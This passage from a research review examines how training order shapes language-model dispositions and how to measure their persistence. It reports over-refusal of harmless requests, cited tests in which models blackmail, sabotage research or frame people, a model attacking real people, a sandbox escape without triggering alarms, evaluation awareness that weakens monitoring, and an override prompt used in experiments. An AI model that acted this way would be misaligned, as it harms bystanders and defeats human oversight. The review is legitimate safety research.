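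Two things make the decline harder to interpret. The middle figure has a standard deviation of 4.5 across seeds, so it is consistent with no effect and with one as large as the first. The most heavily trained model also lost little of its refusal even without safety text, so the safety text had little to prevent. Its web branch still refused 85% of harmful requests after DPO, so it lost at most 15 points. Even so, a 1% share is plausible for commercial-style training. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, about 1.7% as many as its pretraining.

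### Refusing harmless requests

A model that keeps its refusals is not necessarily safer. Lu and colleagues tested this with OR-Bench, which contains both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. The safety branch's protection was 11.3 points on the harmful requests and 13.5 on the harmless ones, so it preserved mistaken refusals at least as well as correct ones. A separate classifier detected at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' answers were. The problem with harmless requests did not appear in the Pythia replication, where both branches refused about 38% of them.

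Lu and colleagues also tested for sycophancy and a range of personality traits and values. The branches' sycophancy ranking changed with the scoring method, and the other tests showed no consistent pattern. Their finding therefore concerns a single disposition, best described as a readiness to refuse anything that sounds dangerous. It provides little evidence about whether late text shapes honesty or concern for others.

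### Reordering fine-tuning tasks

Other studies have changed the order of fine-tuning stages and tested the model immediately after the last one. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two models on three harmless tasks (writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions) in all six orders. After every order, both models complied with more harmful requests than before, and much of the variation between orders was associated with which task came last. They also cite an earlier experiment by Ung and colleagues, in which models lost more of their safety when task training came after safety training than when it came before.

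These results are consistent with recent material dominating, but the experiments could hardly have produced a different result, because they had no shared stage C after the swap. They measured only D(0), which mixes any lasting effect of order with the effect of recency.

Recency alone does not always predict even the immediate result of training. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wanted models to decline both harmful requests and questions they could not answer. Training on safety first and the limits of knowledge second still produced high rates of safety refusal, probably because the second stage also taught refusal and so reinforced the safety training instead of overwriting it. However, this order substantially reduced the models' general ability, while the reverse order achieved both kinds of refusal and preserved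 general ability. The two stages also used different training methods, so the swap changed the order of both the methods and the material.

### The order of methods and the order of content

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, make it possible to separate the two. They used survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, most often gave different answers. They rewrote half of the questions in 25 ways each and built training sets in which anywhere from 0% to 100% of the answers came from one group. A model's agreement score is

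agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which its answer matches the majority of the first and second group. A score of 0.5 means that it favours neither.

Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters went through five training sequences: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by DPO and GRPO in either order. In the first experiment, every stage except the last used a balanced mixture. The models usually ended up more one-sided than their final training set, especially when DPO came last. For Llama-3.1-8B on the political questions, this excess averaged 17.3 points when DPO came after GRPO and 0.2 points when it came before.

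Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the order of the two methods matters. But only the last stage had an unbalanced mixture, so changing the order also changed which method trained on the unbalanced data. DPO directly after SFT exaggerated the imbalance by 17.9 points, slightly more than DPO after GRPO. The result may therefore be due more to how DPO responds to one-sided data than to the training that preceded it.

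A later experiment by Liu and colleagues provides a cleaner comparison, although they did not present it as one. Four of its hundreds of checkpoints started from the same neutral SFT model and were then trained on purely Democratic answers with one method and purely Republican answers with the other.

| Order of methods | Order of content | Final preference |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, then GRPO | Democratic, then Republican | Democratic |
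| DPO, then GRPO | Republican, then Democratic | Republican |
| GRPO, then DPO | Democratic, then Republican | Republican |
| GRPO, then DPO | Republican, then Democratic | Democratic |

In all four rows, the model ends up with the opinions it learned through DPO. Those opinions came from the earlier content in the first two rows and from the later content in the last two. Someone who ran only the first two would have reported that early material dominates, and someone who ran only the last two would have reported the opposite.

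GRPO is weak after DPO, plausibly because DPO tends to leave a model very confident in its answers. GRPO learns from differences between the eight answers it samples for each question. If a model picks the same option 99% of the time, all eight answers will agree for 92% of questions, leaving no differences to learn from on those questions. DPO can still work after GRPO because it compares two answers supplied in advance.

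Each row is a single run with one model, and runs with similar settings gave inconsistent results. After Democratic DPO, GRPO with 80% or 90% Republican answers left the model neutral, while GRPO with 100% Republican answers left it Democratic. The pattern needs to be replicated with more seeds before anyone relies on it.

### Which sequences keep an earlier preference

Liu and colleagues also asked how easily further training removes a preference. They started with eleven SFT models, ranging from wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic, and varied the mix of Democratic and Republican answers in the final stage. With a second round of SFT, every model reached neutrality at a mix somewhere between 40% and 60% Democratic. With DPO, the models kept more of their starting preference. A balanced mix left them close to where they began, and the most extreme models needed a clear majority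 of opposing answers to reach neutrality.

Sequences with both DPO and GRPO were the hardest to reverse, but neither order was consistently harder to reverse than the other. When GRPO came last, 4 of the 11 Llama models, 5 of the Qwen models and 8 of the OLMo models never reached neutrality with any mixture. When DPO came last, 3 Llama models, 7 Qwen models and no OLMo models failed to reach it.

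The longer sequences also included more training on the model's original one-sided mixture. Every stage before the last used that mixture, so a model that went through SFT, DPO and GRPO had trained on it twice before the attempt to remove the preference began, compared with once for a model that went through only SFT and DPO. Some of the extra resistance may come from this additional training rather than from the combination of methods.

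### The same opinions with different histories

Liu and colleagues tested whether models that start from different preferences but agree at the end of training are equally easy to sway. They calculated a flip rate, the share of a model's answers matching its preferred group that switch to the other group's answer after an intervention. One intervention was a prompt telling the model to disregard its instructions and give the opposing answer. Another was further fine-tuning on 40 opposing examples. These are the results for Llama models that had been through three stages.

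| Preference after first stage | Final preference | Flip rate after override prompt | Flip rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Democratic | 54% | 41% |
| Democratic | Democratic | 11% | 28% |
| Republican | Democratic | 6% | 83% |
| Neutral | Republican | 15% | 44% |
| Republican | Republican | 1% | 25% |
| Democratic | Republican | 6% | 62% |

Models that had changed sides resisted the prompt about as well as models that had not, but fine-tuning reversed them far more easily. After only two stages, the difference under fine-tuning was much smaller. If the models had been tested only with prompts, those that had changed sides would have appeared stable.

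The greater stability of a model that was Democratic throughout looks like a lasting effect of early training, but it could also come from having trained on more Democratic answers than a model that began Republican. There are also very few independent training histories. All 297 Llama checkpoints in this analysis descend from three SFT models, one for each starting preference. The two other model families showed the same broad pattern for these interventions, which brings the total to nine SFT models.

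It is also doubtful that the experiment measured opinions. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options but still numbered them from 1 upwards, the measured preference mostly reversed too. A model that had learned to answer "1" to a question about gun laws apparently kept answering "1" when that number stood for the opposite view. The main results also come from reworded training questions, and the effect on other questions was smaller. Much of what the models learned may have been which number goes with which question, which is closer to a memorised fact than to a disposition.

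### Reinforcement learning and distillation

Acikgoz and colleagues found that training order strongly affected mathematics and science scores. Besides SFT and reinforcement learning, they used on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes its own answers and a larger teacher model gives it feedback on every token. Reinforcement learning raised the small model's score to 38.5%, but distillation afterwards lowered it to 28.4%, close to the score from distillation alone (29.2%). Distillation followed by reinforcement learning reached between 38.5% and 43.1%. Each method used one set of problems when it came first and another when it came second, so the two sequences differ in more than order.

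In the same study, models prepared with SFT and models prepared with distillation had similar accuracy before reinforcement learning. After 260 identical steps of reinforcement learning, the SFT models scored between 33.4% and 36.8%, and every distilled model scored higher. As with refusal, models with similar scores responded differently to further training. But these models differed in the kind of preparation they received, not its order, and the outcome measured was a capability, not a disposition.

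### A trace of order inside the model

*Fresh in memory* examined a model's internal activations, whereas the evidence so far concerns models' behavior. The researchers took 16,000 famous people, replaced their names with made-up ones, and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on facts about them in six consecutive stages. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell whether a name had appeared in the first stage or the last. The probe was right more than 90% of the time on names it had not seen before, compared with 50% for guessing.

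Next they trained the model for 30 more passes on the data from all six stages mixed together, so telling the stages apart did not help it fit the data. The probe's accuracy dropped to about 63% and then stayed fairly level. With more natural names and sentences, it dropped from about 80% to 60%. A trace of order can evidently survive a lot of further training that treats all the stages the same. One reason may be that the experiment used no weight decay, so nothing steadily shrank old differences.

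The trace reflects how much the model trained on a stage as well as how recently. Training again on an old stage moved its names to the "recent" end of the scale, but so did training on one stage for 15 passes instead of 5. In many other experiments on order, more training likewise looks like more recent training.

A probe shows only that information is present in the activations, so a trace like this is not a disposition. After extra training, the model could report which of two stages a name came from about 80% of the time, so the information was available to it, but the researchers do not claim that models use it in ordinary operation. Linking the trace to a disposition would require altering it and seeing whether behaviour changed. For instance, researchers could teach a model conflicting rules at different times, then test whether shifting its activations towards "recent" makes it switch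 rules.

The reverse also occurs. Lu and colleagues' branches later behaved differently, even though the internal measurements the team tried did not clearly distinguish them. Probes can supplement behavioural tests of order but not replace them.

### Why early exposure wins in some studies and late exposure in others

The main findings appear to conflict. The table compares how each study varied the timing.

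| Study | Earlier exposure | Later exposure | Same dose? | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* | Mixed in throughout | Midtraining only | Roughly | Earlier on dilemmas, later on jailbreaks |
| Tice and colleagues | Mixed in throughout | Midtraining or the very end | No | Later before post-training; earlier, narrowly, afterwards |
| Sam and colleagues | From the start | From 20% or 60% of the way | No | Depended on how the model generated answers |
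| Feng and colleagues | Mixed into pretraining | A separate later stage | Yes | Later at first, earlier after further training |
| Lu and colleagues | A block, then web text | A block at the end | Yes | Later |

Models that start seeing the material early usually see more of it, and this larger dose could account for much of the early advantage in Tice and colleagues' study. But dose cannot explain why the two studies with equal doses disagree. Feng and colleagues found that early exposure made knowledge of a subject last longer, while Lu and colleagues found that late exposure made refusals last longer.

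The best time for exposure may depend on the outcome measured. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* provides the best evidence for this, since timing had opposite effects on how the same models handled dilemmas and jailbreaks. Late exposure worked better for refusal, both there and in Lu and colleagues' work. Refusing may depend on recognising a few alarming features of a request, which a short block of text can teach, whereas choosing well in an unfamiliar dilemma may need broader practice. However, Tice and colleagues found that brief exposure at the very end did almost as well as exposure throughout on dilemmas, and Sam and colleagues found no consistent advantage for late exposure in resisting harmful requests.

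Recency could explain Lu and colleagues' result, even though the order effect probably did not show after SFT. SFT had just taught every branch to refuse, which could have hidden the effect. The later training was also short. If each answer averaged 500 tokens and the branches saw each one once, SFT and DPO together came to about 110 million tokens. The safety text was then followed by 110 million tokens of training in one branch and 610 million in the other. After 50 billion tokens of shared training, those amounts would be almost the same proportionally, and nobody has checked whether the advantage would remain. The experiment shows only that the effect outlasted one round of post-training, which is a much weaker claim than that it is durable.

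Recency cannot explain why early exposure lasted longer in Feng and colleagues' experiments. The early exposure differed in being mixed with other text, and this may be the most promising explanation. Every early advantage in the table comes from mixed exposure, and the one study that gave a model an early block and then stopped found no benefit from it. On this view, a model that learns something alongside many other subjects stores it in a form that later training disturbs less, whereas when the material comes in blocks, the last block has the most influence. Tice and colleagues' study does not fit this explanation neatly, because documents that made up half of a short final stage worked better after post-training than the same number spread thinly through midtraining. But that final stage also differed in timing and learning rate.

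The studies also differ in the training that came afterwards. Lu and colleagues' DPO rewarded helpfulness and eroded refusals. Tice and colleagues' post-training included 150,000 safety examples among 2.15 million conversations, and about a tenth of its DPO pairs concerned safety. Early exposure might help a model learn from later training that supports the same values, while recent exposure might help it withstand training that ignores them. This is a guess, because no study has put both early-exposed and recently exposed models through both kinds of post-training.

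Scale is the hardest explanation to assess. The early advantage in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* grew with larger models and longer training, while Lu and colleagues' late advantage faded as pretraining went on. These trends are only weak evidence that early exposure matters more in the largest models, because the first rests on two model sizes and the second comes from one model size, in which a fixed window became a shrinking share of the total. Keeping the window at 1% of a 4-trillion-token run would take 40 billion tokens of safety text, about 180 times what Lu and colleagues had collected.

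## Measuring a disposition and how long it lasts

Some of the disagreement between these studies may come from how they measured behaviour. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* found that early exposure worked better for dilemmas and late exposure for jailbreaks, but it measured the two differently. For the dilemmas, it compared the probabilities a model gave to two prewritten choices. For most of the jailbreaks, the model wrote five answers, and the attack counted as successful if any of them complied. A model that complies 10% of the time fails this test about 41% of the time, and one that complies 2% of the time fails about 10% of the time, so the scoring turns a gap of 8 points into one of 31. A study of training order should measure its main disposition in at least two ways, because an apparent effect of order may come from the method of measurement.

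### Questionnaires

The easiest method is to ask the model about itself, but a questionnaire that is reliable for people may not be reliable for models. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, used a clinician-written inventory of 96 everyday situations. Each has six possible replies, which express beliefs such as being incapable or being lovable. When 515 adults took a shorter version, the number of negative replies they chose had a reliability of 0.91. Wu and colleagues also gave the inventory to ten language models before training them. In six of the ten, the belief chosen most often changed when the system prompt changed. No belief led by much, so a small shift could change the ranking, but a researcher who used only one prompt would not have known that.

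The wording of a question can matter just as much. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Anthropic's Claude models on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why. The models answered "what do you think" and "what does Claude think" differently, and the gap was still there in Claude Opus 4.5, a released model.

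Evidence on whether self-reports match behaviour is mixed. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, models that recalled the constitution better were also less likely to resort to blackmail in a test. However, the models had trained on different amounts of text about the constitution, and training on more of it could have improved recall and behaviour separately. Reinforcement learning later improved recall without improving answers to open-ended questions about values.

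Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe a sharper mismatch in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated replays, the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Because a questionnaire would have recorded the right answer despite this behaviour, self-reports are best used as a secondary measure in a study of training order, mainly to find out whether one order widens the gap between what a model says and what it does.

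### Forced choices scored by probability

In a forced choice, the researcher supplies the possible answers and calculates how probable the model finds each one. The model writes nothing. Longer answers are less probable simply because they contain more tokens, so Wu and colleagues used the average per token:

score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_n) / n

Here p₁ is the probability of the answer's first token, p₂ is the probability of the second token given the first, and so on. If a 4-token answer has a total of −6 and a 10-token answer has a total of −12, their scores are −1.5 and −1.2, so the longer answer ranks higher even though its total is lower.

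*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* uses this method because models may refuse to answer or avoid choosing. The method also works on a model that has not yet learned to hold a conversation, so researchers can give the same test before and after fine-tuning. It measures how strongly a model prefers an answer, which can reveal a difference between two branches that always pick the same answer.

The main danger is that the model chooses an answer for its position or option label instead of its content, as apparently happened with the numbered answers in the experiment on political opinions. Shuffling the options helps, and so does scoring the full text of each answer instead of its number. The test items can also be wrong. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* audited its dilemmas and removed some that were mislabeled.

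Wu and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that these choices can reflect behaviour. They wrote several hundred short reactions to ordinary events, from the point of view of someone who feels incapable, and trained models on them. The models then chose "incapable" replies more often. When asked about facts they knew, they also answered "I don't know" roughly three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief. The researchers predicted this before testing, and it held in all five sets of trained models. But the training was designed to produce a strong effect, and a difference of a few points between two training orders might not carry over to behaviour as clearly.

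### Free responses and blind judges

Written answers are closer to ordinary use, but researchers have to grade them, usually with another language model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, for example, compared their judge model's scores with human graders' scores, found high agreement, and repeated the analysis with a second judge model.

A judge can be consistent and still be wrong, especially if it resembles the model it is grading. Kutasov and colleagues found that a preference model, which scores answers by how well they match people's preferences, selected less effective training examples than a language model with specific instructions did. They think the preference model, like Claude at the time, was a poor judge of how an AI should behave in such situations. At least one judge should therefore come from a different developer, and people should grade a sample of the answers.

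The judge should also not know which branch wrote an answer. The students who rated their siblings in the 1999 study knew who was the eldest, and a judge model that sees the label "honesty text first" has the same problem. Suppose that p is the true share of honest answers, s the share of honest answers that the judge marks as honest, and f the share of dishonest answers that it marks as honest by mistake. The measured share is

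s × p + f × (1 − p)

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, true shares of 50% and 40% are measured as 47.5% and 39%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8.5 but keeps its direction. If both branches are instead honest 40% of the time, but the judge expects more honesty from one and marks its doubtful answers as honest more often, f might rise to 0.10 for that branch. The measured shares would then be 42% and 39%, a 3-point order effect created entirely by the judge. Grading more answers would narrow the confidence interval around this false effect without removing it.

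Blinding is easy to arrange with models. The researcher replaces branch names with random codes, mixes answers from all branches and checkpoints in one batch, and fixes the grading instructions before seeing any results. The answers may still reveal the training order. For example, a branch that has just finished a block of mathematics may put equations in its advice. The researcher can check for this by asking the judge to guess which branch wrote each answer. If the judge guesses better than chance, the grades need rechecking, perhaps using only the answers it could not identify.

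Blind graders can still be accurate. Nine clinically trained raters read replies from Wu and colleagues' inventory without knowing which belief each was meant to express. They identified the intended belief for 79.5% of replies, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

### Tasks in which the model acts

The most direct method is to give the model a task and see what it does. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) placed four models in simulated scenarios as research assistants at an AI company and tested whether they would sabotage safety research. These tasks come closest to the behaviour developers worry about, but their results also depend heavily on capability.

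凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's research, describes a test that can separate disposition from skill. Researchers asked Claude Mythos 5.2 to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can do. The model refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, it got out without triggering an alarm 45% of the time, or in about 16% of all runs. The refusal rate is a better measure of disposition, and the 45% success rate is a better measure of skill. If one training order made a model more willing to try but less likely to succeed, the overall rate might not change, so a study should report attempts and successes separately.

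The models in most experiments on training order are too small for long tasks of this kind. For a model with 1 billion parameters, forced choices and short written answers are more realistic, perhaps with a few simple actions such as deciding whether to report a failed test.

### The breadth test

A disposition covers many situations, so an order effect should count as a change in disposition only if it also appears in situations unlike the training material. Kutasov and colleagues' results show why. Their tests gave a model the opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases on average. The table shows how this rate changed after different kinds of fine-tuning.

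| Training material | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with good behaviour | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most interesting because the training material differed so much from the test. The model was trained only to advise people facing a dilemma, but in the test it had to act for itself. This model also did best on a broader automated audit of misbehaviour. The quality of the answers mattered as well as their subject, since the rate of misaligned actions was 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution.

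Without the audit, the last two rows would look equivalent. Something similar happened with a released model. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those scenarios. A test that resembles the training material can therefore miss a problem that a less similar test would reveal.

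Broad effects may be the exception. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes on behalf of another Anthropic team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement in a statement of research priorities, but it is consistent with the experiments of Kutasov and colleagues, who had to try many datasets before they found ones that worked broadly. Someone studying training order should expect narrow effects unless they can demonstrate broad ones.

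One way to do so is to write two sets of test items before training starts. The near set resembles the value-related material, and the far set differs from it in subject, format and the model's role. The far set must also differ from the shared material C, or C may teach both branches the answers. The researcher then calculates

breadth = order effect on the far set / order effect on the near set

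Wu and colleagues used a similar ratio. They trained models only on immediate reactions to events, then tested them on other expressions of the same belief, such as how they explained a setback. The shift on the untrained kinds of item was 0.70 to 1.38 times the shift on the trained kind. For training order, a reasonable rule would be to call an effect dispositional only if the far effect has the same sign as the near effect and is at least half as large. An effect of 12 points on the near set and 3 on the far set has a breadth of 0.25 and would fail. Researchers should use the ratio only when the near effect is clearly established, because it is unstable when that effect is close to zero.

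Test items on a different subject from the training text can still be too similar to it. Wu and colleagues found that no test reply appeared word for word in the training text and only 1.7% shared a run of five words with it. Even so, the third of items whose intended replies most resembled the training text shifted by 39 points, and the third that resembled it least shifted by 15, so similarity accounted for some but not all of the effect.

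### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave well because it has recognised the test. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to be 0% misaligned in Anthropic's evaluations, but it had realised when it was being tested. The problem has since become more common. According to 凤凰网's account of UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

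That figure measures how often the model considered the possibility, which may not have changed what it did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower measure from Anthropic, based on the model's internal activations. A judge model connected signs of test awareness to a specific choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether test awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

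If two branches are equally likely to suspect a test, their suspicion may shrink the measured order effect without reversing it. The problem is worse if training order affects suspicion itself. Suppose both branches misbehave 20% of the time when they don't suspect a test and 2% of the time when they do. If the first suspects a test in 50% of runs and the second in 80%, their overall misbehavior rates are 11% and 5.6%. The second looks about twice as safe, even though both behave identically when they hold the same belief about whether they are being tested.

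Dividing the runs into suspicious and unsuspicious ones would expose the problem in this example, but it relies on detecting suspicion accurately. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to suspicion. The division can also mislead if the scenarios that arouse suspicion are also the ones most likely to elicit misbehaviour. A better approach is to vary the cue directly by writing each scenario in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one with realistic detail, and giving both versions to both branches. If the order effect is the same size in each version, suspicion is unlikely to explain it. cheema calls such consistent behaviour "evaluation invariance".

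Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but Järviniemi and colleagues found its justifications for this invalid. They recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A study of training order would therefore keep those runs in the main analysis and report a separate result without them.

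### Testing persistence

A persistence curve shows how the order effect D(t) changes during further training. Producing one takes four steps.

1. Save every branch once it has finished both blocks, and test it. This gives D(0).
2. Train all branches on the same C, with the same examples in the same sequence, and save copies after, say, 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens. Forgetting often slows down, so tenfold steps are more informative than equal ones.
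3. Test all the copies with the same items and grade the answers in one mixed, blind batch. If the researcher grades each checkpoint as it arrives, a change in the judge model could look like a change in behaviour.
4. Plot D(t), with error bars based on variation between training runs, and compare it with the minimum size chosen in advance.

The other persistence tests use copies of these saved models, so that one test cannot interfere with another. The simplest test is to train the copies on an unrelated task such as chemistry or code. If the order effect survives, it does not depend on the model continuing to practise the behaviour. The researcher should also check that the training changed the model, for example by confirming that its chemistry improved, because even a fragile effect could survive training that was too light to change anything.

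Training against the disposition is a more demanding test. The researcher fine-tunes each copy on examples of the opposite behaviour and records how many it takes to bring the rate down to a fixed level, such as 50%. This supports a claim about resistance only if the copies start at similar rates. A copy that starts at 90% may need more examples than one that starts at 70% because it has further to fall. Much of the existing evidence of persistence comes from less demanding tests. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on constitution documents survived reinforcement learning, but they had chosen tasks that reward harmlessness, which were the most likely to reduce misalignment anyway. Their result shows that the two kinds of training work well together, but not how the models would respond to training that rewards deception.

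Researchers can vary the prompt format without further training by presenting the same question as plain text, as a conversation, or with a different name for the assistant. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 was considerably more likely to sabotage research in a fictional scenario when the AI in it was not called Claude. An order effect that appears only under one name or format may be real, but it is narrower than a general disposition. Researchers should use every format at every checkpoint. Otherwise they may mistake an effect of format for an effect of training, a possibility that *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* left open.

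The last test applies when the behaviour has disappeared. In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured his memory for lists of syllables by how much faster he could relearn them, which could reveal a trace of a list he no longer remembered. The equivalent for a model is

savings = 1 − (examples needed to restore the behaviour / examples needed by a control)

where the control had neutral filler in place of the value-related text but otherwise the same training. Savings of zero mean that the earlier exposure no longer helps. Huang and colleagues' finding that models became aligned again faster than they had the first time is a result of this kind, though it concerned exposure in general and not its order.

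| Test | What a remaining difference between the orders supports |
|---|---|
| Repeated tests during shared training | The effect outlasts this amount of this material |
| Training on an unrelated task | The effect does not depend on continued practice |
| Training that pushes the other way | One order makes the behaviour harder to remove |
| Different prompt formats | The effect is not tied to one way of asking |
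| Relearning speed | One order leaves a stronger trace after the behaviour has gone |

### When two orders look equal at first

In an invented example, A consists of conversations in which an assistant tells the user that it has failed at a task, and B is computer code. Both branches then train on C, ordinary instruction data in which assistants nearly always sound confident. The test measures how often a model admits that it has failed. The strength of the tendency can also be expressed in log-odds,

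x = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability of admitting failure. A value of 0 means 50%, and equal steps in x have less effect on p near 0% or 100%. Suppose that C lowers x by the same amount in both branches.

| Tokens of C | A then B | B then A | Gap in log-odds | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.2% (x = 4) | 95.3% (x = 3) | 1 | 2.9 |
| 100 million | 92.4% (x = 2.5) | 81.8% (x = 1.5) | 1 | 10.6 |
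| 1 billion | 73.1% (x = 1) | 50.0% (x = 0) | 1 | 23.1 |
| 10 billion | 4.7% (x = −3) | 1.8% (x = −4) | 1 | 2.9 |

The gap in log-odds stayed the same throughout, but a researcher's conclusion would depend on when they tested. With 200 test conversations per branch, the first gap is only about 1.6 standard errors, so a researcher who tested only at the start would probably report that order made no difference. A single test after 1 billion tokens would suggest a large effect, and one after 10 billion would suggest none. Someone who tested only at the start and the end would conclude that there had never been an effect.

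A forced choice scored by probability could have revealed that gap at the start, because it measures the strength of the preference directly. It would also help to distinguish this case from one in which the branches actually start equal. If both began at x = 3.5 and then fell to 1 and 0, the forced choice would show no difference at first, and the later gap would mean that one order had made the tendency more resistant to C. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, report that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning adopted different values, depending on which description of intended behaviour they had trained on beforehand. Those descriptions differed in content, so the result shows that earlier material can steer later learning, but not that its order matters.

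Log-odds should not replace percentages, because users are affected by how often a model hides its failures. In percentage points, the effect in the table does grow and then almost vanish. If the researcher had decided in advance to call the effect durable only if it exceeded 5 percentage points after 10 billion tokens, the effect would not qualify, even though the difference in log-odds had not changed.

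Relearning could still detect the difference at that stage. Suppose that every 100 new examples of admitting failure raise x by 1, and that a control which never saw A has fallen to x = −6. To reach 50%, the A-then-B branch needs 300 examples, the B-then-A branch 400 and the control 600, so the two branches save 50% and 33% relative to the control. All three learn at the same speed, but the two branches start closer to the target, which barely shows in the starting rates of 4.7%, 1.8% and 0.2%.

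## A worked study design with sample sizes

Suppose a developer has text that promotes honesty and text that promotes pleasing users, and wants to know which to train on first. This invented study uses three datasets of 500 million tokens each. In A, assistants admit their mistakes; in B, they keep their users happy; and N is neutral text about chemistry and geography. The outcome is the percentage of test conversations in which a model admits that it failed at a task, even though the user hopes to hear that it succeeded.

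The study tests whether putting A before B changes that percentage by at least 3 points after 10 billion tokens of identical further training. The 3-point threshold is a judgement about how large a difference would change the developer's plans.

### Five sequences from one checkpoint

The researcher makes five copies of a checkpoint and trains each on 1 billion tokens: A then B, B then A, A and B mixed, A then N, or N then A. Every copy then gets the same short stretch of general text, the same post-training and the same further material, C. The researcher tests each copy after post-training and again after 100 million and 1 billion tokens of C. Only the two main orders, A then B and B then A, continue to 10 billion tokens of C.

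In this example, the five sequences score 60, 66, 65, 64 and 67 on one of the tests.

| Contrast | Result | What it isolates | What stays tied together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-then-B minus B-then-A | 60 − 66 = −6 | Swapping the two blocks | The position and recency of both blocks |
| A-then-N minus N-then-A | 64 − 67 = −3 | Moving A alone | A's position and its recency |
| A-then-B minus A-then-N | 60 − 64 = −4 | Following A with B instead of neutral text | B's own effect and any weakening of A |
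| B-then-A minus N-then-A | 66 − 67 = −1 | Preceding A with B instead of neutral text | B's own effect and its influence on how the model learns A |
| Mixed minus the average of the two main orders | 65 − 63 = +2 | Mixing instead of separate blocks | How concentrated the material is and when it comes |

The neutral text lets us split the 6-point order effect into two parts. Moving A earlier accounts for 3 points. The other 3 arise because B lowers the score by 4 points when it comes after A but by only 1 when it comes before. The Norwegian study of men whose elder siblings had died also separated two things that normally occur together.

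B may do more harm after A because it weakens what the model learned from A, or because any text about pleasing users has more influence when it is recent. Two more sequences, B-then-N and N-then-B, would distinguish these explanations. Every model in the design also sees A, so the design cannot measure A's total effect or provide the control for a relearning test. One extra run in each lineage, on neutral text alone, would provide the missing comparison.

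For N, neutral text written by people is safer than text written by a language model. A model trained to be honest might pass on some of that tendency even through an essay on chemistry. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave models a preference for a particular animal and had them write sequences of numbers. Other models trained on those numbers sometimes picked up the preference, even when they had started from different parameters and seen their pretraining data in a different order.

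### Keeping the branches comparable

The researcher cuts each block into training sequences once, and every copy that uses the block trains on each of those sequences once. If only 200 million tokens of A exist, it is better to shorten the blocks than to repeat text. All five copies use the same seed to shuffle the sequences within each block, so the two main orders differ only in which block comes first.

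The learning rate stays constant through both blocks and falls during the general text that follows. This is a version of the warmup-stable-decay schedule described in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), in which the rate rises to a peak, stays there and then declines to zero. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* also supports a late decline. In all 19 of its comparisons, the best results came from lowering the rate only during the last 10–40% of the period that began when the specialised text first appeared.

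However, a constant learning rate may exaggerate the order effect a developer would see in practice. *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* (2026) argues that a falling rate averages out the effects of order. The researcher should therefore repeat the main comparison in a few lineages with the rate falling throughout both blocks.

All copies also start with the optimizer's running averages from the checkpoint, keep them when the blocks change, and reset them at the start of post-training. Weight decay should have little effect over such a short period. Lu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0000745 for their blocks of safety text and web text. With a typical weight decay of 0.1 and half a million tokens per step, 1,000 steps on the second block would leave the first block with 99.3% of its direct weight. Under those settings, weight decay could not explain why safety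 text worked better when it came last. Bergsma and colleagues found that learning rate, weight decay and batch size together determine how quickly the influence of earlier text fades, so a study should report all three.

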